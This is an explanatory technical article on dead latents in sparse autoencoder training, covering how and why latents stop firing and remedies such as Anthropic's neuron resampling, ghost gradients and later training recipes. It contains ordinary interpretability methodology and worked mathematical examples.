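# Dead feature resampling in sparse autoencoder training

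## Why latents in a sparse autoencoder stop firing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network to split those activations into interpretable parts. It has thousands of hidden units, or latents, but only a few should be active on any one input. Some latents stop activating during training, and from then on they barely learn. In October 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a remedy called dead feature resampling, which resets the inactive latents at set points during training so that they point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly.

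Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons are poor units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. Researchers train SAEs to look for those directions. Each latent stands for one direction, and the SAE is trained to reconstruct every activation vector by adding up a few of them. A dead latent uses memory and computing time but contributes no direction to the reconstruction.

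*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of latents end up dead in standard SAEs with about 4,000 latents. In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton wrote that the dead share grows with the size of the SAE and can easily pass 50% in very large ones, even with resampling.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Bricken and Templeton's team trained their SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Let x be one vector of activations from that model, with n = 512 entries, and let m be the number of latents, which ranged from 512 to 131,072. The SAE computes a list of latent activations f and then a reconstruction x̂:

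f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Row i of the encoder matrix W_e is the encoder vector of latent i, and b_e holds one bias for each latent. The sum inside the brackets is the latent's pre-activation, which ReLU replaces with zero if it is negative. Column i of the decoder matrix W_d is the decoder vector of latent i, which has length one and gives the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The SAE subtracts the vector b_d from the input and adds it back to the output.

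Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to lower the loss

L = (1/|X|) Σ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ )

where the sum runs over the training vectors in the set X and |X| is their number. The first term is the squared length of the residual r = x − x̂, the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The second is the L1 penalty: ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations, and the coefficient λ sets the price of activity.

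### How a latent gets stuck

Take a single latent with encoder vector w, bias b and decoder vector d. Its pre-activation is z = w·(x − b_d) + b, and its activation a equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. On one input, the gradients of the loss (the slopes that training follows downhill) are as follows:

- for the decoder vector d: −2a r
- for the encoder vector w: (λ − 2 d·r)(x − b_d) if z is positive, and zero if z is negative

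If a latent's pre-activation z is negative on every input, its activation a is always zero, so its decoder weights receive no gradient. The ReLU also zeroes the gradients of its encoder weights and bias b. The L1 penalty contributes no gradient either, because it penalizes only nonzero activations. None of the latent's own parameters can then learn, however useful its direction might have become. The latent can fire again only through changes to b_d, a vector shared by all latents. The live latents keep changing b_d, which can raise or lower the dead latent's pre-activation.

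The factor λ − 2 d·r also shows how a live latent ends up in this position. Raising a slightly from zero adds λ to the penalty and reduces the reconstruction error by 2 d·r, per unit of a. Gradient descent therefore lowers a small activation unless d·r exceeds λ/2, so the decoder vector has to line up well enough with the residual, the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained. (Bricken and colleagues describe the error as a mean over the vector's n entries, but their formula uses a sum. With a mean, the threshold is nλ/2.) A latent with a random decoder vector rarely meets this condition. In 512 dimensions, the overlap between a random direction and the residual is typically about 4% of the residual's length, and it has the wrong sign half the time.

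Each time such a latent fires, the update tends to reduce its pre-activation on similar inputs. Once the latent stops firing, nothing pushes its pre-activation back up. Senthooran Rajamanoharan gives the same explanation in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. The sparsity penalty pushes activations down whenever a latent fires, and a latent that fires too rarely gets too little gradient to become useful again.

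How many latents die depends on the training settings. Bricken and colleagues saw more deaths with high learning rates, small batches, long training, and redundant data (too many tokens from the same text or repeated passes over the same dataset). They also list the choice of optimizer as a factor. They base this list on experience and publish no experiment that isolates each factor, but most of it fits the mechanism. A single large update can take a latent from firing often to never firing, and a small or repetitive batch makes the update more likely to reflect a few unrepresentative inputs.

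Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to set the size of the next update. These averages go stale while a latent is inactive, so if it then fires briefly, it can receive a disproportionately large update that silences it again. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), Wang and colleagues switched to SparseAdam, a variant that updates a latent's weights and averages only when the latent is active. They report that this substantially reduced the number of dead latents in large SAEs.

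### When a latent counts as dead

Nobody can check a latent against every possible input, so in practice "dead" means that it has not fired over some stretch of data. The length of that stretch varies widely between papers. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. Anthropic used 2 million tokens in January 2024 and 10 million in its *Circuits Updates* (April 2024). Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), also typically used 10 million. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, flagged latents during training after 256,000 examples without firing.

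The choice matters most for latents that fire very rarely. Take one that fires on one token in ten million. If its firings fall independently, each window gives a different chance of recording it as dead:

| Window | Used by | Expected firings | Chance of no firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 million | Bricken and colleagues | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 10 million | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*; Anthropic, April 2024 | 1 | 37% |
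| 2 million | Anthropic, January 2024 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 256,000 | Simon and colleagues | 0.03 | 97% |

Death rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, the count of dead latents rose in some SAEs when very few latents were active per input. Those latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to show up in the window of one million samples.

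### The ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues had already found latents of this kind in 2023. They measured each latent's density, the share of tokens on which it fires, and plotted the densities on a logarithmic scale. Many of the plots had two peaks, which in one run were near one token in 100,000 and one token in ten million. Almost all latents in the denser group were interpretable, but almost none in the sparser group were. The team called the sparser group the ultralow density cluster and judged it to be an artifact of training. More of its latents died with longer training, which suggests that many were gradually dying. A count of strictly dead latents misses these, so the team preferred to track the size of the denser group.

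Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work on a different one-layer model and described the result in a comment published with the paper. Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fell into an ultralow density cluster. These latents had nearly identical encoder vectors but different decoder vectors, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The same encoder direction appeared when Nanda trained with another random seed, and attempts to interpret it failed. When Nanda trained an SAE whose encoder vectors had to be orthogonal to that direction, a new cluster formed around a different one. These results are only loosely comparable with Anthropic's because Nanda's cutoff for ultralow density was one token in 10,000, high enough to include latents that Bricken and colleagues would have placed in their denser group.

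In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan offered a more mundane explanation for the consistent direction across seeds, which had looked like a property of the language model itself. They found that the latents in the cluster put almost all of their encoder weight on a small number of neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Nearly every other latent puts similar weight on these neurons, but the useful ones also have large weights elsewhere.

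Their explanation starts with the vector b_d, which the SAE subtracts before encoding. Because of this subtraction, a neuron whose activity hardly varies gives the encoder a nearly constant, nonzero input. A weight of the opposite sign on that input lowers the pre-activation on every example, just as a negative bias would. Whenever the gradient favors a smaller activation, training therefore lowers the latent's bias and also moves these weights in the direction that suppresses firing. If a latent never found a useful decoder direction, the gradient only ever reduces its activation, so its other weights shrink toward zero and the suppressing ones remain. Every latent receives the same constant inputs, so the encoder vectors of these latents align, but nothing comparable aligns their decoder vectors.

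On this account, the underlying problem is that the L1 penalty kills latents before they learn to represent anything useful, and the common direction is a by-product. Nanda's failed fix is consistent with this, since blocking one direction leaves the penalty in place. The three researchers present the account as a hypothesis. They say they confirmed some of its implications on larger models, but the note gives no figures.

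### Latents that are dead before training

An L1 penalty cannot explain why the same SAE, with the same settings, has many dead latents on one network and few on another. Simon and colleagues found that almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein model, the rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Most of the dead latents were already dead before the first training step, though the researchers had expected to find that unusual activations disturbed the gradients.

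Latents stop firing in the affected layers because a few activation dimensions take large, nearly constant values on every input. For example, if one dimension always sits near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a latent with an encoder weight of −0.01 on that dimension gets −10 from it and never fires, while a latent with a weight of +0.01 gets +10 and fires on every input.

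In the general case, let μ be the mean activation vector and σ the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. Before training the biases are zero, and the pre-activation of a latent splits into two terms:

z = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is a fixed shift, the same for every input, and the second varies with the input. For random encoder vectors of length one, the shifts are approximately normal across latents, with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√n. The varying term has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√n. A latent is dead if its shift is so negative that the varying term never makes up for it on any of N test inputs. The largest of N normal draws lies about C standard deviations above the mean, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Hence a latent dies when its shift falls below −C‖σ‖/√n. Dividing by the standard deviation of the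 shifts cancels √n and leaves a single ratio, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, which the three researchers call outlier severity:

P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

With 100,000 test inputs, C is about 4.26. At γ = 1 the formula gives a dead rate of Φ(−4.26), or about one latent in 100,000. The rate rises to Φ(−0.85), or 20%, at γ = 5 and to Φ(−0.28), or 39%, at γ = 15. The dead rate cannot pass 50%, because half of all random encoder vectors point toward the mean. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations on each input can have far more dead latents, since a latent with a positive pre-activation may still never rank among the k.

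Simon and colleagues computed γ for 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, and compared it with the death rates of untrained SAEs. Without fitting any parameters, they found a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, where 1 means identical order) of 0.82 for latents with permanently negative pre-activations and 0.89 for those that never reach the top k. Higher γ therefore goes with more death, but the formula predicts the actual rate less exactly. In some protein-model layers it overstates the rate by 5 to 15%, because real activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution and an occasional extreme input activates a latent that the formula counts as dead. The researchers had to rescale every token to a common length before computing γ, since without that step the correlation within one vision model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61.

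Training can undo this kind of death, but only through the shared bias b_d. If b_d moves to μ, the fixed shift disappears. In experiments on synthetic data, where the researchers could set γ directly, b_d covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was 30 or more, it covered 50 to 70% in 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of latents were still dead. When they froze b_d, the latents with negative pre-activations never revived.

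The bias b_d is slow to reach the mean activation μ for two reasons. The gradient of an encoder weight scales with the size of the input and the gradient of the bias does not, so the live latents learn to reproduce the mean long before b_d does. They then remove the error that was driving b_d toward the mean. With all the other weights frozen, b_d reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps at γ = 20, compared with 87% after a million steps of ordinary training. The absolute size of the mean also matters. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have γ near 15 and both began with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean activation is 160 times larger. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

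The obvious remedy is to start b_d at the centre of the data, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every input. Simon and colleagues report that this left almost no dead latents on ESM3, where 83% had been dead, and reduced the dead share on AlphaFold3 from 98% to less than 5%. These were top-k SAEs, so the totals include latents that failed to rank in the top k. The paper is inconsistent about the two starting figures, giving them as rates at initialisation in the introduction and as rates after training in an appendix. Either way, the dead share fell, and the recovered latents were useful. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73.

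The point used to centre the inputs has to be robust to outliers, because a few tokens with extreme values can pull the arithmetic mean away from the typical input. On one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs, reduced that share to zero.

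Bricken and colleagues already initialized the decoder bias b_d to the geometric median in 2023, so a displaced mean can explain only a few of the dead latents that led them to use resampling. Language models also tend to have low γ anyway.

Latents can also die because a few directions account for most of the variance in the activations, which centring does not fix. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal directions account for 99% of the variance. Latents that happen to align with those directions rank in the top k on every input, leaving 73% of latents dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the activations so that all directions have equal variance removed these deaths.

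The remaining cause of dead latents is training itself, which centring does not prevent. Simon and colleagues used a centred ReLU SAE on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, with no latents initially dead from a displaced mean. They raised the L1 coefficient in steps, and at the highest value, 0.1, about 80% of the latents died during the run.

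## How resampling resets dead latents

Dead latents receive no gradient, so Bricken and colleagues revived them by overwriting their weights, a procedure they called neuron resampling.

### The six steps

The training run lasted 1 million steps. The procedure was as follows:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's current loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
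3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and make it the latent's decoder vector.
5. Scale the same input to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors and make it the latent's encoder vector. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the values that the Adam optimizer has stored for every changed weight and bias.

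All four resets happen in the first tenth of the run, so a latent that dies after step 100,000 is not reset in the remaining 900,000 steps. Bricken and colleagues do not explain this schedule. The 12,500-step window covers only the second half of each interval between resets, so a newly reset latent has 12,500 steps to settle before its firings count.

The team measured the loss to place the new latents on inputs where the SAE performs worst. The sample of 819,200 inputs equals 100 training batches, which gives a wide choice of inputs it handles poorly. They offer no reason for squaring the loss. If the L1 penalty is small, the loss is roughly the squared length of the residual, so its square grows with the fourth power of that length. An input with a residual twice as long is therefore about 16 times as likely to be chosen. Because the draw is random, inputs with moderate losses can also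 be chosen, which makes the dead latents less likely to all land on a few outliers.

The new decoder vector has length one, like the others, but its direction matters more. To stay active, the latent needs a decoder vector that lines up with the residual r, and a badly reconstructed input x lines up with r much better than a random direction does. If we ignore the bias b_d, x is the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and r. When x̂ and r are perpendicular, as in a least-squares fit, x·r = ‖r‖², so the cosine between x and r is ‖r‖/‖x‖. If the residual is half as long as the input, the cosine is 0.5.

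The new direction only roughly approximates what the reconstruction is missing, because it also includes the parts of the input that live latents already reconstruct. The published procedure also copies the input without subtracting b_d, so each new decoder vector contains some of the average activation that b_d already supplies.

Bricken and colleagues call resetting the encoder's length and bias crucial because it ensures that the latent fires only weakly on inputs similar to the chosen one and so interferes little with the rest of the SAE. Setting the bias to zero also removes any large negative bias that was keeping the latent from firing.

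A drawback of the zero bias is that the latent now fires on any input with even a slight positive overlap with its encoder vector. If the inputs lie symmetrically around b_d, that is about half of them, so resetting 1,000 latents adds about 500 weak activations to a typical input. In a list of possible improvements in the code repository *A quick SAE implementation*, interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy asked whether the zero bias makes reset latents fire too often, but added that changing it had not seemed promising.

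The team gives no reason for resetting Adam. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradients and a running average v of their squares, and each update is roughly the learning rate times m/√v. The reset clears averages that describe the old weights, which is the obvious reason to do it, but with Adam's default settings there is little left to clear. A latent that has not fired for 12,500 steps has had zero gradient throughout, and v is multiplied by 0.999 at each of those steps, which leaves about four millionths of its earlier value.

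Starting m and v from zero creates a different problem, because v builds up more slowly than m and m/√v is too large for a while. Adam corrects for this at the start of training using a count of the steps taken, but common implementations keep one count for a whole weight matrix, and the correction has worn off by step 25,000. Unless the programmer also restarts the count, the first update to a reset latent is about three times the learning rate. If the gradients keep the same sign and size, the updates exceed six times the learning rate within about ten steps. Conmy's list also includes the question of whether there is a better way to reset Adam.

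### A worked example

Suppose the sample contains only four inputs, with losses 1, 1, 2 and 4. The squares are 1, 1, 4 and 16, which add up to 22, so the probabilities of selection are:

| Loss | Squared loss | Probability | Probability without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/22 (5%) | 1/8 (13%) |
| 1 | 1 | 1/22 (5%) | 1/8 (13%) |
| 2 | 4 | 4/22 (18%) | 2/8 (25%) |
| 4 | 16 | 16/22 (73%) | 4/8 (50%) |

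Say that the draw picks the input with loss 4, and that this input is the two-dimensional vector x = (3, 4), which has length 5. Take all biases as zero, ignore the L1 penalty, and let the live latents' encoder vectors have an average length of 1. The reset latent then gets these weights:

- decoder vector: d = x/5 = (0.6, 0.8)
- encoder vector: w = 0.2 d = (0.12, 0.16)

When the SAE next receives x, the latent's pre-activation is w·x = 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1. Because this is positive, the latent fires with activation 1 and adds 1 × d = (0.6, 0.8), one fifth of x, to the reconstruction. In general, this fraction is 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, which is 1 in this example.

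The small scale helps keep the reset latent from adding too much to what the live latents already reconstruct. Suppose they reconstruct 0.6x. The residual is then 0.4x, with length 2, which gives the loss of 4. Adding the reset latent raises the reconstruction to 0.8x and lowers the loss to 1. If its encoder vector were five times longer, matching the average length for live latents, it would add all of x, which would raise the reconstruction to 1.6x and the loss to 9.

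Even at the smaller scale, several latents together can overshoot. The procedure draws an input separately for each dead latent, so with ten dead latents, about seven would be reset to the input with loss 4. Each adds 0.2x, so together they bring the reconstruction to 2x and raise the loss from 4 to 25. Exact repeats are less common in a sample of 819,200 inputs, but the contributions of latents reset to similar inputs add up in much the same way.

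### Evidence that resampling works

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling reduced the total loss and increased the number of latents in the denser, mostly interpretable group. It did better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights from the standard initialization, though they publish no figures for either comparison. Because they introduced their changes to the standard autoencoder at different times, and the changes can interact, they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). They list resampling third among these changes in rough order of importance, after the shared bias b_d and the use of separate encoder and decoder weights.

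In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Conmy independently compared random weights with a version of Anthropic's method on a different one-layer language model. The main measure was loss recovered, the share of the language model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. A score of 0% means performance is the same as when the activations are replaced with zeros. On SAEs with about 131,000 latents, random weights gave a slightly lower L0 (the average number of latents active on one input) but much less loss recovered than the version of Anthropic's method.

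In almost all of Conmy's runs, loss recovered rose sharply at each reset. L0 also jumped, then soon fell back to slightly above its earlier level. One would expect this brief jump if reset latents with zero bias fire on many inputs at first and then become more selective. Conmy also cut the learning rate to a tenth after each reset and raised it back to normal over 1,000 steps. This helped, though less than the choice of resampling method. The lower learning rate would also counteract the oversized Adam updates that can follow a reset, though Conmy does not give that as the reason.

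Conmy examined five training choices, and only SAE width ranked above resampling. The experiments were informal, and Conmy stopped many runs early. Most runs used about 245 million tokens, or 60,000 steps, enough for only the first two of the four scheduled resets. Conmy did not measure whether the revived latents were interpretable.

Nanda's replication offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Nanda gave rarely firing latents fresh random weights, found a large cluster of ultralow density latents, and suggested that these simpler resets might explain the cluster's size. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, only about 7% of latents had ultralow density and 4% were dead, but the two studies also used different language models and density cutoffs.

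### The lottery ticket suggestion

Bricken and colleagues suggest that resampling may be compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the hypothesis in 2018 to explain why large networks train well. They argued that a large network with random starting weights contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", whose starting weights happen to be well suited to training. Such a subnetwork can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from those same weights.

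Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, each SAE latent's starting weights are like a ticket. A few latents start close to a useful direction and survive, while others start badly and die. Bricken and colleagues connect resampling to this hypothesis because resetting dead latents gives the SAE more chances to find promising directions, but they do not test the connection.

Extra chances do not seem to fully explain the benefit of resampling, because random reinitialization also gives every dead latent another chance, yet it did worse in their experiments and in Conmy's. Resampling seems to do better because of where it places the new latents. A latent copied from a badly reconstructed input already overlaps with the residual, while one with random weights usually has to develop that overlap before the L1 penalty makes it inactive again.

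### Loss spikes and divergence

Bricken and colleagues were not satisfied with the procedure. It caused spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. They expected that better methods existed and were still looking for them.

Joseph Bloom ran into the same problem when training SAEs on GPT-2 Small, as described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Both the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty spiked after each reset. When many latents were dead, a reset was a little like restarting training. Bloom had to wait for the losses to level out before the next reset, and again after the last one. A run with about 50,000 latents, 1 billion tokens and three resets took around 20 hours and cost about $10 in computing time. Frequent resets can make training diverge, perhaps because the SAE hasn't recovered from one reset before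 the next.

Bloom observed anecdotally that resampling also seemed to help remove latents that fire on a large share of tokens. These latents improve the reconstruction but are generally hard to interpret.

### Resampling in toy models

Nobody knows the true list of features in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a reset latent matches a real one. Anthropic's toy model of superposition avoids this problem because its features are known. It is a small network trained to compress those features into a space with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. An SAE trained on the compressed activations should learn one direction for each feature, and researchers can check whether it does.

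Callum McDougall built a teaching exercise around this setup for ARENA, a London training programme in AI safety engineering. The exercise first appeared in *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, and McDougall substantially revised its resampling methods in December 2023. Students train SAEs on several instances of a toy model with five features, all weighted equally in the toy model's loss, and use resampling to revive dead latents. The training animation shows resampled latents in red, and every instance eventually represents all five features.

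The 2023 procedure suits a model like this unusually well. Suppose four latents have each learned one feature and the fifth is dead. Inputs that contain only the missing feature then account for nearly all of the loss, so the procedure almost always draws one of them. Scaled to length one, that input is exactly the direction the SAE lacks, so the reset latent starts with the right decoder vector. In a language model, however, an activation vector usually combines many features, so a latent copied from it starts with a mixture of features that it has to learn to separate.

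Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2024 that SAEs on toy models typically recovered the feature vectors perfectly without resampling, whereas SAEs on real language models tended to need resampling or a similar technique to perform well. In some toy models with many more features than dimensions, the team did need resampling to get a good match between the true features and the learned directions, but they were unsure how meaningful this result was.

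They also found that when they varied the width and sparsity penalty of an SAE on a toy model, there was usually an obvious transition at the true number of features, but they had never seen one as clean in a language model. They concluded that, without major changes, toy models of superposition were a poor place to develop better SAE training methods.

The exercise remains in ARENA's course material, though no longer among its main SAE lessons. In October 2024 McDougall moved most of the SAE material into a separate set and recommended it to most students over the more theoretical set on toy models. *New ARENA material* describes another reorganization in early 2026 that split the main SAE lessons between sections 1.3.3 and 1.4.2. The toy-model exercises are now in section 1.5.4, "Toy Models of Superposition & SAEs". ARENA's report on its May and June 2026 course still lists superposition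 and sparse autoencoders among the topics of the interpretability week.

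## Ghost gradients and the recipes that dropped resampling

In January 2024, three months after Anthropic published resampling, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton described a replacement that they said worked significantly better. Their method, ghost gradients (or "ghost grads"), adds a loss term that trains dead latents to explain the residual, instead of overwriting their weights. By April, Anthropic had stopped using both methods because so few latents died under its new training recipe.

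### A loss for dead latents

Write z_i for the pre-activation of latent i and d_i for its decoder vector. For each input x, Anthropic's note gives these steps:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual r = x − x̂ and the reconstruction loss ‖r‖².
2. Run a second forward pass through the dead latents only, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens. Replace the ReLU with an exponential, which gives the output g = Σ exp(z_i) d_i.
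3. Scale this output to half the length of the residual: ĝ = s g, where s = ‖r‖ / (2‖g‖).
4. Compute the error E = ‖r − ĝ‖².
5. Multiply E by c = ‖r‖²/E, which makes it as large as the reconstruction loss, and add the result to the total loss.

The gradient calculation treats s and c as constants. If c could vary, the added term would equal ‖r‖² regardless of the dead latents, so they would get no gradient from it. If s could vary, raising all the dead latents' pre-activations together would change nothing, since step 3 would scale the output back to the same length.

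With r held fixed as well, the gradient for a dead latent's pre-activation is

∂(cE)/∂z_i = −2 c s exp(z_i) d_i·(r − ĝ)

Gradient descent therefore raises z_i when d_i points toward the part of the residual that the dead latents do not yet explain. This works because the exponential is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, while the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. A dead latent can add more to the output only if its pre-activation becomes less negative.

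Jermyn and Templeton chose half the residual's length so that the dead latents' output would be too small, which tends to push their pre-activations up. Raising all the dead latents' pre-activations together lowers E only if cos θ is greater than ½, where θ is the angle between ĝ and r. If ĝ were as long as the residual, cos θ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. When θ is greater than 60°, the net push on the pre-activations is downward, but the loss also turns the decoder vectors toward r − ĝ, which narrows the angle.

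For example, let r = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and suppose the only dead latent has d = (1, 0) and z = −3. Its output is exp(−3) d, or about (0.05, 0), which step 3 scales up to ĝ = (1, 0). The dot product of r − ĝ = (0.2, 1.6) with d is 0.2, so z rises. If step 3 scaled the output to the full length of the residual instead, ĝ would be (2, 0), the dot product would be −0.8, and z would fall.

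### The case for doubling the compute

Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents with this method, and often none. At the same number of live latents, the SAEs performed as well as or better than those trained with resampling. The note includes no figures for these comparisons.

Ghost gradients roughly double the compute needed to train an SAE, so they save compute per live latent only if more than about half the latents would otherwise die. If a fraction p die without ghost gradients, training takes 1/(1 − p) times as much compute per live latent as it would with no deaths, compared with about 2 times as much under ghost gradients. Jermyn and Templeton argued that a smaller SAE with ghost gradients was often the better use of compute, because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling.

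Joseph Bloom, whose resampling runs on GPT-2 Small had shown loss spikes, adopted ghost gradients early. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists them among the three most useful changes, along with gradually increasing the learning rate at the start and setting b_d to the geometric median. The 12 published SAEs had about 25,000 latents each. Very few latents were dead, and most of those were in the early layers. Since Bloom credits all three changes, this result is only weak evidence for ghost gradients alone.

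### A bug that improved training

In February 2024, Tom Conerly of Anthropic reported a bug in the company's implementation. For the first K steps of training, the code had marked every latent as dead, so the ghost loss applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, even though that measure excludes the ghost loss.

Conerly also qualified the January claims. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer language models, but in initial experiments they made little difference on larger ones. The team did not understand well why or when ghost gradients helped.

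### Google DeepMind's comparison

In 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the original version of ghost gradients with resampling on models ranging from GELU-1L, a small one-layer language model, to Pythia-2.8B. Ghost gradients kept latents alive and beat training with no remedy, but at a given L0 they typically recovered less loss than resampling did.

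Rajamanoharan differentiated the ghost loss and found that the update to each dead latent's weights grows as the number of dead latents shrinks. This happens because step 3 scales the combined output of the dead latents to a fixed length, so each one contributes more when there are fewer of them. In a wide SAE, the last dead latent can receive an update orders of magnitude larger than it would if many others were dead. Rajamanoharan saw no reason why reviving one latent should depend on how many others are dead.

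The fix was to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead, so if 10% are dead, the loss shrinks to a tenth. This consistently improved results and made ghost gradients competitive with resampling. Rajamanoharan thought more principled corrections probably existed. One reason to agree is that the dead fraction is the exact correction only if all the dead latents' decoder vectors point the same way. If M dead latents fire equally in perpendicular directions, the length of their sum grows as √M, so each latent's share shrinks as 1/√M and the fix overcorrects.

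The flaw may also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. With the original loss, Rajamanoharan's results kept improving as the period in which all latents counted as dead grew from zero to 100,000 steps. With the corrected loss, the length of that period made little difference. Rajamanoharan conjectured that treating every latent as dead had helped by shrinking the update to each one, which the correction already does.

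Removing step 5 had little effect on performance. This may be because the error E equals ‖r‖²(5/4 − cos θ), so it already grows with the size of the residual. If c is computed separately for each input, it depends only on θ, the angle between the dead latents' output and the residual, and equals 0.8 when the two are perpendicular.

The ranking depended on which activations the SAE was trained on. In GELU-1L, resampling did comparatively better on MLP neurons (the MLP is the feed-forward part of a layer), and ghost gradients did better on the MLP's output. The team kept resampling as its default because it saw no compelling reason to switch, but thought further improvements to ghost gradients might change that.

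### The April 2024 recipe

Anthropic had already reported in March 2024 that several earlier techniques no longer gave meaningful improvements after other changes to its training process, including bug fixes. It added notices to its January and February posts saying that its views on ghost gradients had changed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a survey published in May 2024, called the method suboptimal.

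Some later papers use the name for a different loss. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), "Ghost Grad" trains only the top-ranked dead latents, which is closer to AuxK, OpenAI's auxiliary loss for TopK SAEs.

Anthropic published its new recipe in April 2024. The team considered the most important change to be in the sparsity penalty. The 2023 SAEs had decoder vectors of length one, while the new ones can have any length, and the loss is

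L = (1/|X|) Σ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖ )

where f_i is the activation of latent i. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. With it, the penalty depends on how much each latent actually adds to the reconstruction.

This change alone does not help a latent survive, because the latent's direction must still overlap with the residual by more than λ/2. Two other parts of the recipe more directly affect how latents die.

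One is how the weights are initialized. Anthropic gives the decoder vectors random directions and a fixed length, typically about 0.1, then sets W_e to the transpose of W_d. With biases of zero, a latent then fires only on inputs that have a positive dot product with its decoder vector. If the initial reconstruction is small, the residual is close to the input, so the decoder vector of each active latent already points toward part of what remains to be reconstructed. Resampling aligned the encoder and decoder vectors of reset latents in a similar way, by building both from one input.

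The match becomes less useful in very wide SAEs. With m random decoder vectors of length ρ in n dimensions, the initial reconstruction of an input x is about (mρ²/2n)x. For n = 512 and ρ = 0.1, that is 1.3x with 131,072 latents but 10x with a million, which is far too large. Anthropic said that the initial reconstruction loss grew with m and that the initialization probably needed improvement.

The other is the timing of the penalty, whose coefficient λ rises linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training (10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000). While λ is zero, any positive overlap with the residual is enough for a latent to grow. This fits the diagnosis in Anthropic's February note that the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction.

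Under the new recipe, less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, measured over 10 million samples. Neither resampling nor ghost gradients lowered the loss further, which is unsurprising because reviving the remaining dead latents would have enlarged the live set by about 1% at most. The team left open whether resampling live but "low value" latents might help.

Anthropic did not test every change separately, so it is unclear which ones kept the latents alive. The recipe also clips large gradients, lowers the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training, and no longer subtracts b_d from the input before encoding. The team judged changes by the training loss, which it acknowledged was not the ultimate goal.

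Google DeepMind used a similar approach for Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs from 2024. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), DeepMind also started these SAEs with matching encoder and decoder weights, raised the sparsity penalty gradually, and used no separate loss for dead latents.

### Dead latents return at larger scale

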